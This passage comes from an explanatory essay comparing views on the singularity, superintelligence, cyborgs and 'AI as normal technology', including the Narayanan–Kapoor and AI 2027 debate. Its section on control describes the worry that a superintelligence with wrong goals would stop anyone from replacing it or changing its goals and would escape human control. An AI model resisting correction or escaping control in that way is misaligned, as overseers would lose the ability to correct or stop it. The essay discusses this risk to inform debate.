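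Vinge considered superhumanity essential to a singularity, so he would not use the term for the simplest version of Hanson's case, in which emulations run at human speed. It is less clear whether he would use it for faster emulations, since in 1998 he granted that sped-up uploads would be weakly superhuman. He added that even if immortal, they would still be limited by the original blueprint.

Part of this disagreement is therefore about terminology. Vinge and Hanson could agree on every event in the scenario and still disagree about what to call it. Hanson complained on the mailing list that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". But they also disagreed about whether people could understand a world with superhuman minds in it, which agreeing on a name wouldn't settle.

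### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future with neither superintelligence nor a singularity, and cyborgs have no special role in their argument. They still expect AI to change a great deal, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

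Their argument depends on the gap between inventing a method and changing how people live. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan divides this gap into four stages. Researchers invent language models, companies turn them into products such as code editors, early users write simple programs with them, and organisations eventually adapt to what the technology makes possible. Each stage has its own speed limit. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, losing many games along the way. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them crash that often.

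Hospitals have reasons for caution too. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. People may also adopt AI quickly but use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they are better evidence about early adoption than about the present.

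The most detailed reply from critics comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the keenest users set the pace of adoption. A doctor doesn't need the hospital's permission to ask a chatbot for advice, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The group also rejects the comparison with self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need decades of data.

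Their strongest point is that AI companies have few regulations to satisfy and can use a new model as soon as it works. An intelligence explosion could therefore start and finish inside a laboratory while hospitals were still deciding whether to adopt the previous year's software. The resulting superintelligence could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to simplify regulations.

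Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that even self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on an AI's power are external. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious harm of not modernising it, and a better algorithm would not reform the institutions responsible.

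The strength of this answer depends on whether greater intelligence can overcome the obstacles. Some it clearly can't, because no program can get ten years of drug trial results in a week. But a very capable system might design a shorter trial, or find a treatment so effective that regulators would accept less evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also think society *should* keep many of the limits. If governments removed them and AI then spread quickly, the prediction would fail, but partly because governments hadn't followed the recommendation.

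Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the use of tools, including AI. This makes the forecasting prediction hard to refute, because a human team that can use the AI should at least match it, unless the people overrule it when it is right, as chess players eventually did. The persuasion prediction is narrower than it sounds, because an AI could win every debate without getting anyone to act against their own interests.

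This dispute is also partly about a word. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan described AI systems that could make most of a chief executive's big decisions. Many people would call such systems human-level AI or beyond. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world, but they chose "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception to the history of technology.

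### A different worry for each idea

The main worry about superintelligence is control. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear extinction from AI generally think that activating a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be irreversible, because it would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of such a system to building a perpetual safety machine. LeCun replies that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species and that people have no significant incentive to build it into AI. This is a good point about deliberate design, but it doesn't cover unintended goals that a system picks up in training.

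This worry doesn't depend on speed, since a superintelligence that took two hundred years to build could still escape human control. Drexler's services would ease the fear of a single disobedient agent, but not the fear that people will use obedient services to do harm. Alexander (2019) also raises this second concern in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*.

The main worry about a singularity is that people will lose the ability to foresee changes and the time to adapt to them. This could happen even if every machine did exactly as its owner asked. In Hanson's economy, wages might fall below what a human needs to live on, while the wealth of those who owned land and machines grew about as fast as the economy. A pensioner with a few shares could live comfortably, but a cleaner with no savings might be destitute within months. There would be plenty of money to support the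 cleaner, but it might arrive too late if a government took two years to set up a new benefit. If the economy doubled every month, output would grow almost seventeen-million-fold in that time.

Slower change would allow more time, but people might not use it. The conflict over AI that Jedlička imagines could happen even if AI spread gradually, unless governments protected some people's roles or redistributed some of the gains.

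Cyborgs could raise questions about identity and inequality even in a world without superintelligence, in which everything else changed slowly. If an implant changes what a patient wants, it is unclear whether the person who agreed to the operation consented on behalf of the person who wakes up. If an implant that doubled its user's earnings cost as much as a house, rich families could buy an advantage that poorer ones might never make up.

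Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI might make it easier to control, but it could also concentrate wealth and power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. If they are wrong about AI, preparing only for unemployment and bias could leave people facing a system that nobody could switch off.

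### Three sentences from a public debate

In public arguments, people often move from one idea to another within a sentence. These three examples are invented.

The sentence "AI doubles every four months, so it will outsmart us all by 2030" makes one claim about accelerating change and another about superintelligence. METR's measurements support the first claim for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Better evidence for the second would be similar progress in work that is hard to check, such as negotiation or running a laboratory, and signs that AI systems were becoming far more capable than the best people rather than catching up with them.

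The keeping-pace claim about cyborgs is that we needn't worry about the machines because we will merge with them. The number of people with implants is almost no evidence for or against this. Repeating the test drawn from mixed chess teams every year, as the machines improve, would provide much better evidence.

The argument that there is no point in making rules because nobody can know what comes after AGI relies on the event-horizon thesis. Past forecasts are relevant evidence for judging that thesis. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that it got the direction of the social effects mostly wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Social effects were therefore hard to predict even without a superhuman mind.

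The speaker's conclusion doesn't follow either. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's social effects are unpredictable, and they conclude that governments should prepare to respond to harms nobody foresaw. For example, a hospital can prepare for software failures by keeping paper copies of its patients' drug charts, without knowing which software will fail.
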